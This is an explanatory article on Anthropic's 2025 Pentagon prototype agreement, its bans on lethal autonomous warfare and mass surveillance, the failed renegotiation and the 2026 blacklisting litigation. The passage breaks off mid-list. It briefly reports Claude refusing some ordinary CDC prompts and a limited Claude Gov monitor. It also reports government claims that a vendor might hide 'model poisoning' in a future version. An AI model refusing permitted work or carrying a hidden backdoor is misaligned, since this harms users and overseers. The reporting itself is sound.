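# Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract for frontier AI and the dispute that followed

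## The July 2025 awards and what the contract papers show

On 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements with four American AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to prototype military uses of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude, a large language model: a system trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions, writes code and, when it has tools, carries out tasks on its own. The company barred two military uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 it refused to lift those restrictions. The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. A federal judge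 in California overturned that designation in August 2026. A month later an appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a parallel designation under a second statute, as Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter recount in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (Since September 2025 the Defense Department, or Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War, and the court papers use that name.)

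The military already had Claude before the July 2025 agreement. As far as public spending records show, the agreement committed about $2 million to early-stage work.

### Claude in defense use before the award

The section on undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of that earlier use. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, through other firms. R&D World reports that in November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir, a data analytics company with large defense contracts, and Amazon Web Services to bring Claude into secure government systems. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, again through partner platforms. Anthropic did not introduce Claude Gov publicly until June.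 Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, describes Claude Gov as less prone than the civilian model to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, which allowed the company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing arm, approved Claude for cloud work at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. Those are the highest cloud certifications for unclassified information, including sensitive information the government calls "controlled unclassified".

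None of this required Anthropic to have an agreement with the office that made the July awards. In its complaint, Anthropic calls the 2025 deal its first direct agreement with that office.

### The office and the instrument

The office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon formed it in 2022 by merging several older organizations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which dated from 2018, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Its stated mission is to speed up the military's adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield" (CDAO, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies to Address National Security Mission*, 2025). *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) traces the awards to the government's interest in ChatGPT after 2022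 and to the Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit the department created in 2024 to push such models into weapons development, command and control, intelligence and administration.

CDAO used prototype other transaction agreements rather than ordinary procurement contracts, and the official notices describe each award as fixed-amount. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this type of agreement as a flexible but legally binding instrument for funding research and prototypes outside some of the rules that govern traditional contracts. Contrary to the notices, DefenseScoop called the awards "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contracts, an ordinary type under which an agency places orders as needs arise.

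The type of agreement affects what outsiders can find out. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, because they are not covered by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buying. A second federal database did list them, but in late February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to a system that requires a login. Anyone tracing the money therefore relies on one-paragraph award notices and commercial copies of the database entries.

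### Four awards with one template

OpenAI received its award a month before the other three companies. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the others. The July notice includes a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC and does not mention xAI. CDAO's announcement of the same day has xAI in that place, so AIQ Phase must be the entity that holds the xAI award.

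| Company in the notice | Agreement number | Notice date | Ceiling | Obligated at award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| AIQ Phase LLC (xAI) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |

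The purpose in all four, worded almost identically, is to develop prototype frontier AI capabilities for "critical national security challenges" in both warfighting and enterprise domains. "Enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for its office and business functions. CDAO's announcement adds that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" across a variety of mission areas. In these workflows, a model carries out a chain of tasks with limited supervision.

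The companies' own descriptions are milder, and they differ. OpenAI (2025) wrote of transforming the Pentagon's administrative operations, with examples such as health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defense, and did not mention warfighting. Anthropic promised to work with the department to find where frontier AI could help most, then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on the military's own data. It also promised to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, drawing on its experience in forecasting risks, and to exchange technical insights, performance data and operational feedback.

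Anthropic described the agreement more modestly in its complaint eight months later. It said the agreement committed it to scope and develop use cases with the department and, "eventually", to design a prototype service. The company says it did the scoping and that officials told it Claude was the best solution for some of the proposals, but it does not say it delivered a prototype. A plaintiff has reasons to describe an agreement in a particular way, but this narrower description fits the money involved better than the announcement does.

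### Following the money

An agreement's ceiling is the most the government may pay under it, and an obligation is money the government has legally committed. At award, CDAO obligated $1,999,998 to Anthropic, about 1 percent of the agreement's $200 million ceiling. It obligated a total of $7,999,992 to the four companies, whose ceilings add up to $800 million.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the entry for Anthropic's agreement on a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, shows no later obligation. It lists both the total and the *potential* value as $2.0 million, "100% Funded". The $200 million figure appears only in the pasted text of the original announcement. Most likely, the ceiling gave CDAO room to add work by later amendment, and the agreement as first signed contained no priced options anywhere near that sum. But the entry was last modified on 15 August 2025, and the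 copy shows 13 percent of a two-year term elapsed, which dates it to around the middle of October. It would not include an obligation from the following winter. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, for Google, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, for AIQ Phase, have the same dates and amounts, so they would also miss any later obligations.

OpenAI's entry is more recent. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* covers changes up to 31 March 2026, a month after OpenAI signed an expanded agreement covering classified networks. By then the award's potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the total obligated was still $2.0 million. If OpenAI, which stayed on good terms with the Pentagon, had drawn no more than that, Anthropic seems unlikely to have drawn much more before its relations with the Pentagon collapsed in February. This is an inference from a rival's contract record, and a database entry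 can lag behind the agreement it describes.

The $2 million also does not measure what the Pentagon spent on Claude, because money for a model can run through many other contracts. Poulson found a separate $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command that almost nobody had noticed. It was roughly 75 percent larger than OpenAI's CDAO obligation. Claude reached military users mainly through partners' platforms, so any Pentagon payments for that access would be in the partners' contracts.

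The dates also differ. The July notice gives an estimated completion date of July 2026, while HigherGov's entry has Anthropic's agreement running from 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027. Anthropic and the California court both call it a two-year agreement, so the later end date is probably correct, and the notice's estimate may cover only the first round of work. OpenAI's entry, by contrast, originally gave an end date of June 2026, which an amendment extended by a year.

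### What the released papers contain

For more than a year the public had little beyond these notices and press releases. Then in September 2026 came The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages that the outlet had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages comprise the 2025 agreements with all four companies and later amendments to them, many heavily redacted. (The Intercept dates all four deals to July 2025, though OpenAI's was a month older.)

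The main provision common to all four agreements is a two-way exchange of information. The companies give the Pentagon feedback on its strategies for adopting frontier AI, briefings on how their models perform, case studies of applications, and projections of where the technology is heading. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for defense uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for future AI adoption. All four agreements also provide for tabletop exercises, in which the companies' engineers and policy experts work through simulated scenarios with defense staff. The stated hope in all four is that the exchange will allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in fields that include intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

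The companies are also to predict what dangers the next generation of models might bring, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". The Intercept attributes this task to "the contracts" without saying how many include it. Anthropic had already mentioned the task in its own announcement.

Other details each come from a single company's papers and don't, on their own, show what Anthropic agreed to. Google's agreement calls for the company to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics and techniques and to lead several seminars on responsible AI. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside military units and includes a section titled "System Oversight" that the government blacked out entirely. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements.

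Amendments made during the work added new deliverables, the items a company must hand over. The government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. This is a serious gap because those descriptions would show what the companies built.

A page's presence in the release also does not prove that the parties signed it. The request asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the pages bears a draft marking. But reporters questioned one OpenAI document, which has a clause on how rarely the company's models should refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days after that said it was not the final text. Nobody has raised a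 similar doubt about Anthropic's papers.

### Testing the criticisms against the text

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning in military conflict, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". She also saw a contradiction in Anthropic and OpenAI professing firm red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after they signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military, and she thought this cast doubt on the contractual limits the companies described.

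The quoted text partly supports this. It describes a working partnership rather than a plain sale of software, and its stated aims include improving "military advantage" and military decision making. But Anthropic had already announced most of the arrangement in outline in July 2025, including the exchange of technical insights, the risk forecasting, and the models trained on defense data. The papers add details, the most striking of which is the access to operational briefings. The clause on engineers inside military units, which best fits the word "lockstep", comes from OpenAI's 2026 amendment.

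The text contains much less about targeting and killing, neither of which appears in the passages that The Intercept quotes from the agreements. "Autonomous systems" appears as one example in a list of fields where refined models might help, which is not a commitment to build such systems. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon's $13.4 billion budget request for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in 2026 covers unmanned and remotely operated drones and weapons. But the phrase is far broader than what Anthropic ruled out, which its complaint defines as lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". A company could help with a drone's navigation, or with software that patches networks by itself, and still comply with that restriction. Goodfriend's contradiction holds only if "autonomous systems" meant weapons that kill without a human decision. The released text does not show that it did,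 though the redacted deliverables might.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the risk forecasting. She told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored speculative dangers that make the technology look impressive. She also called it a "subversion of democratic processes" when AI labs take over life-and-death judgments about risk.

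The conflict of interest is clear from the agreements, since the same firms sell the models, advise on the strategy for adopting them and forecast what could go wrong. There is less support in the text for the larger charge. Companies "can help DoD gain a better understanding" of risks, which is an adviser's role, and the quoted passages don't give them the power to decide anything.

How much an adviser's word counts depends on whether anyone else is checking, and Khlaaf's older criticism is stronger on this point. In 2025 she told DefenseScoop that proper testing takes far longer than the period in which CDAO made these awards, and that the Pentagon had just cut its office for operational testing in half. DefenseScoop asked CDAO how it had vetted the four models beforehand. An official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks during the prototyping and was following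 "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought CDAO had missed an opportunity to say that it would work closely with the companies on testing. He also asked whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numerical values that encode what a model has learned, because the government could use them to examine a model far more thoroughly. Anthropic answered, "we do not share our model weights."

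Khlaaf also worried that if the military fine-tunes a model on critical data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. This concern bears directly on what Anthropic promised to build. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic ever trained a prototype on such data or, if it did, what protections the agreement required.

### Did the agreement contain the two restrictions?

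The most important unknown in Anthropic's papers for the later dispute is whether the July 2025 agreement barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. If it did, CDAO itself had agreed to the limits that the Pentagon later called unacceptable. The Intercept quotes no such clause from the agreement, but it doesn't report that one is missing either.

The California court found that Anthropic's usage policy for defense work, the contractual terms on what a customer may not do with its models, had contained both restrictions "at all times". That finding is undisputed and is good evidence that the Pentagon used Claude under those terms. But the court describes the policy as one that the Pentagon's platform partners agreed to, which suggests that it applied to access through contractors, and does not say whether CDAO's direct agreement incorporated the same policy. Anthropic's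 complaint refers to terms in its "existing contracts with the government" and to a special addendum for government users, but it does not quote the July agreement either. That agreement may have adopted the usage policy by reference, as commercial software deals commonly do, or it may have left usage terms for later, since the work began with scoping and there was not yet a product to restrict.

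OpenAI was more explicit than Anthropic at the time. It said in its June 2025 announcement that every use case under the award had to comply with its usage policies. Anthropic referred only generally to "strict usage policies" in its announcement and named neither restriction. In 2026, Anthropic did not answer when The Intercept asked about its contract.

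## Anthropic's limits on military use and the failed renegotiation

Anthropic maintains that the Pentagon never had permission for either use, whether or not the July 2025 agreement spelled out the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the two uses "have never been included in our contracts" with the department. That could mean that every contract ruled them out, or only that nobody had ever ordered such work. The company's lawyers were more specific in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal. They wrote that Anthropic has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. When the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partner platforms, that policy came with a government addendum that prohibited both uses, among other things.

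### How the limits worked

Anthropic's general *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who reach it through cloud providers and resellers. One clause lets the company tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a commentary on the terms, objects that the public cannot find out which exceptions Anthropic has granted. The objection is fair, since most of the public detail about the defense version came out through the lawsuits.

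Anthropic described its early exceptions openly. When it offered two Claude 3 models to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud, it announced that selected agencies could use them for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military activity. The rest of the general policy stayed in force, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons.

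By January 2026 the defense policy was much looser. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, as well as foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic (2025) had tightened the general policy for ordinary users in September 2025 by adding a section that listed forbidden attacks on computers and networks. The defense policy still contained the two restrictions. An earlier Gizmodo article contrasted the surveillance limit with OpenAI's policy, which restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so might allow lawful monitoring.

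The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: contract terms, training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, and software that monitors activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The other two layers remain, but the training is adjusted so that Claude Gov refuses less, and the contract terms are looser.

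The California court called those terms "a purely contractual limit". Once a model is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts, so it has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy. If a unit used Claude to compile files on Americans, Anthropic would have to learn of it from a partner, a leak or a newspaper. It could then seek the usual remedies for breach of contract and decline to deliver the next model.

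In early coverage, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic imposed the two restrictions both in its contracts and through safeguards built into Claude. For Claude Gov, this conflicts with the court's finding about the usage policy, but the report has some basis, because training can make a model decline a task whatever the contract allows. In 2025, for example, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. According to Lawfare's summary, the government's case in court included a fear that undisclosed guardrails of this kind could endanger troops and civilians. But the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use, with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. These tests have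 a reasonable chance of catching a refusal serious enough to matter in combat.

### From GenAI.mil to the missile question

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025. The platform offers generative AI models to the department's 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Anthropic and the Pentagon had begun discussing offering Claude on it that September. The Pentagon then insisted, for the first time by Anthropic's account, that the company remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

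Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief negotiator, later explained the change on a podcast, transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). Michael said he had read the AI contracts after taking over that portfolio and found "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using AI for battlefield management and for defense against a missile attack. He attributed them to the Biden administration. His page count is hard to check, but Anthropic acknowledges that its addendum prohibited more than the two uses. Michael also disliked depending on a single supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that defense leaders had realized how indispensable Anthropic was and saw a risk of losing access.

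A meeting in early December did lasting damage to relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical in which Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for US soil, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. According to Michael, Anthropic's representatives thought they could "work on" a case in which AI aims a laser at drones attacking a base, but told him to call if a missile left two minutes to respond. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders stated at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to phone in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions.

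The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of the discussion. Michael says that Anthropic denied his version and that 20 people on his side heard the exchange. Anthropic's lawyers say the company never asked for a role in approving operational decisions. The California court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

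These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a company that offers exceptions on request is in effect telling its customer to call, even if it never wanted a place in the chain of command. The hypothetical also exposed an ambiguity about whether missile defense counts as "lethal autonomous warfare." The term fits poorly, since shooting down a missile need not kill anyone. But Amodei later defined fully autonomous weapons as those that leave humans out entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets, and an automatic missile defense could fit that definition.

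### The memorandum and the emails

Talks then stalled for weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill, as Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban report in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (2026). During the lull Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand on Anthropic into a rule for every vendor. His memorandum of 9 January 2026, a strategy for military AI, required an "any lawful use" provision in any contract through which the department buys AI services. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes the operative passages. Officials had 180 days to insert the language, and they were to deploy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth also accepted a trade-off that Anthropic would not have: "the risks of not moving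 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.)

In the same memorandum, the Department of War (2026) gave the military services 30 days to provide CDAO with up-to-date catalogs of their data at all classification levels. So the Pentagon was opening more of its data to AI systems while removing vendors' limits on what those systems could do with it.

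The memorandum left Michael little room to accept either restriction. But it did not require a decision in February, because its 180-day period began on 9 January and ran into July.

Michael wrote to Amodei on 14 January, "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei replied the next day, explaining Anthropic's proposed limits in detail. He wrote that they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that he did not want to second-guess how the department runs its operations. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Michael's answer that the guardrails were "just not workable" and that Anthropic had "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also refused to treat defensive systems separately, because the Pentagon recognizes "no distinction in our world" between defensive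 and offensive weapons, and this ruled out what might have been the easiest compromise on the missile question.

The two men were still trading drafts a month later. In a 15 February email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces in part, Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". By then the argument was public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and had discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth had said that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

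The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) points out that Michael held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic, which is a reason to treat his account of the talks with some care. His stock explains little about the Pentagon's position, which Hegseth had already put in writing for all vendors.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or compromised. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

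He threatened that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Those two views of the company are hard to reconcile, but the threats make more sense as bargaining, since both pressed Anthropic to make the same concession. An official could also believe that Claude was valuable without the restrictions and unacceptable with them. That belief is about contract terms, however, and gives no reason to think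 that Anthropic would tamper with its product.

The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. Anthropic said on 26 February that this language was "framed as compromise" but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Amodei told Michael by email that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In his public statement the same day, he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. He promised that if the Pentagon chose another supplier, Claude would remain available for as long as a smooth handover required.

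The Intercept places the break in a different negotiation from the one the court describes. It says Anthropic refused a follow-up to the July 2025 agreement that would have put its technology on classified networks without the two prohibitions. The accounts are compatible if the talks began with GenAI.mil and had widened to classified networks by February. The Pentagon wanted the same clause in both places, and after 9 January it wanted it in every AI contract, so it would have been hard to limit a concession to one platform. Claude was already running on classified networks through partners, so the refused deal must have concerned new terms or more direct access rather than a first deployment. This explanation is a reconstruction, and The Intercept was still waiting for classified-network papers from every company except OpenAI.

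### The argument for vendor limits

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. It argued for the weapons restriction on the grounds that its models were not reliable enough. Large language models can produce results their developers did not intend, and the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Amodei told WBUR (2026) that there is "a basic unpredictability to them" that nobody has solved. In a weapon that picks its own targets, an unintended result could kill civilians or American troops. Amodei also doubted that a machine could match the judgment of trained soldiers, and he wanted oversight arrangements that do not yet exist.

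Anthropic presented its restriction on fully autonomous weapons as a judgment about current models that could change as models improved. It did not object to military AI in general or to autonomy in principle. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine, and he wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such weapons more reliable, but by Amodei's account the Pentagon did not accept.

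Anthropic's main argument against surveillance was legal. Existing rules date from a time when the government could collect far more information than its analysts could read. That limit protected people where statutes did not, and AI removes it. The company also worried, on technical grounds, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Better engineering might resolve the objection about weapons, but it could never resolve the one about surveillance, because a perfectly reliable model would make the legal problem worse.

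### The argument against them

The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what the military may do, and that elected officials and their appointees answer for decisions within those limits. Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that when the government buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer doesn't tell it where to fly. He scorned Anthropic's appeals to Claude's "constitution", the company's document on how the model should behave, and asked, "What about our Constitution?"

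He also made a practical argument, quoted in The New American, that exceptions don't work because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. Every unforeseen case would require another negotiation, possibly during a fight. CDR Salamander, who once planned operations in Kabul around the restrictions that allied governments placed on their troops, recognized the problem. He wrote that a commander might have 2,500 soldiers in a district but only 100 who could take part in combat. Such restrictions make operations harder to plan even when nobody breaks them, because planners have to work around them in advance.

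The point applies to Claude even though Anthropic could not switch it off. A department that honors its contracts must treat a contractual ban as binding, and its lawyers might stop an operation that would breach it. "Veto" is therefore a fair word for a ban's effect on planning, although Anthropic could do nothing once an operation had begun. Both sides were arguing about future uses, and Amodei told the department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation.

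Michael's aircraft comparison works better against the ban on mass surveillance than against the restriction on autonomous weapons. Manufacturers state the speeds and loads beyond which their planes become unsafe, and Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons resembles such a warning, though a manufacturer's warning seldom binds an air force by contract. The surveillance ban is more like telling the customer where to fly. Anthropic was objecting to the purpose, which requires a stronger justification than knowing its own product well.

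Critics also doubt that the military needs a vendor to protect it from unreliable weapons. In a *Times of Israel* blog post, Yudilevich notes that Pentagon rules already require developers to test autonomous weapons for unanticipated behavior, and he quotes Michael Horowitz, a former defense official, as saying that US forces have used such weapons for more than 40 years. Yudilevich accepts that this record comes from older technology. The testing rules are also department policy, not statute. According to GovCIO, Hegseth's January memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Using a weapon could therefore count as a "lawful use" even if the Pentagon had waived some of the tests that, on the critics' argument, make Anthropic's restriction unnecessary.

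### Where the two rules give different answers

Amodei wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A Pentagon intelligence office could, for example, buy phone location records for several million Americans from a data broker. Each record reveals little by itself, but the office could ask Claude to link them, work out where each phone is at night and during the working day, and flag the owners who attended a particular protest or visited a particular clinic. A staff of analysts would have needed years to do this, but a model can do it routinely. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Amodei said of such analysis, "That isn't illegal; it was just never useful before".

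The "all lawful uses" clause permits the project if he is right about the law, but Anthropic's restriction forbids it either way. The table shows how both rules apply to this case and some similar ones.

| Use of Claude | Under the two restrictions | Under "all lawful uses" |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing one foreign agent through bought location records | Yes | Yes |
| Profiling millions of Americans from bought location records | No | Yes, unless a law forbids it |
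| Profiling millions of Americans from illegal wiretaps | No | No |
| A drone that selects and kills people with no human involved | No | Yes, if it meets the law on weapons |
| Automatic interception of an incoming missile | Unclear | Yes |

The disagreement is confined to lawful uses that Anthropic would still refuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) calls the restrictions "two exceptions we requested to the lawful use" of Claude. A Pentagon promise to obey the law therefore could not settle the dispute. Amodei made this point to Michael, noting that US law allows some domestic surveillance.

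Anthropic's rule also has a weakness, because "mass" has no obvious threshold. Location records for everyone near a military base on the night of an attack might cover 50 people or 50,000, and an investigator would need to know beforehand whether the search counted as "mass." The Pentagon's clause avoids that problem by letting legislators and courts set the limit. But they move slowly, and until they act, the department's own lawyers would decide most cases in secret. Michael's side could answer that Congress should therefore change the law on bought data. Amodei himself says members of both parties in Congress already object to the purchases.

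## The blacklisting of Anthropic and the two court rulings

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February 2026, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Donald Trump announced on his platform Truth Social that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

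These three actions differed in scope. Trump's order applied to every federal agency, including those with no part in national security. Hegseth's ban applied to private companies and, read literally, would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The designation covered what the Pentagon buys, directly or through contractors.

Agencies obeyed Trump's order quickly. According to Judge Rita Lin's August judgment in the California case, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its government AI platform the same Friday, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion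 dollars if they remained in place.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made the designation under two laws. Congress passed the older one, now Section 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and control, or weapons. It addresses the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system to spy on or degrade it. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under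 secretary for intelligence.

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of any federal agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases of information technology, whether or not they are for national security systems. The agency head must find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work. The agency must normally notify the supplier and hear its objections first, but in urgent cases it may act at once and hear them afterwards. Section 4713 also defines the risk more broadly than the older law does. The threat may come from "any person" rather than an adversary, and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

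Challenges under the 2018 Act must be filed in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of notice, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in the federal district court in San Francisco, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit challenge on 9 March.

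| Date in 2026 | California (Section 3252 and the two orders) | Washington (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin suspends all three actions | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Judges uphold the designation, 2-1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

### The four-page memorandum

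In the California case, the Pentagon's written reasons were essentially a four-page memorandum by Michael, its chief negotiator with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the conclusion it was supposed to support.

Michael also made a technical argument. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In a declaration of 17 March, he still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers had conceded that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running on a Pentagon system. They now argued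 that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it, and the lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

The rest of the memorandum concerned Anthropic's conduct. Michael described a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" that had turned into an "unacceptable national security threat" in four steps:

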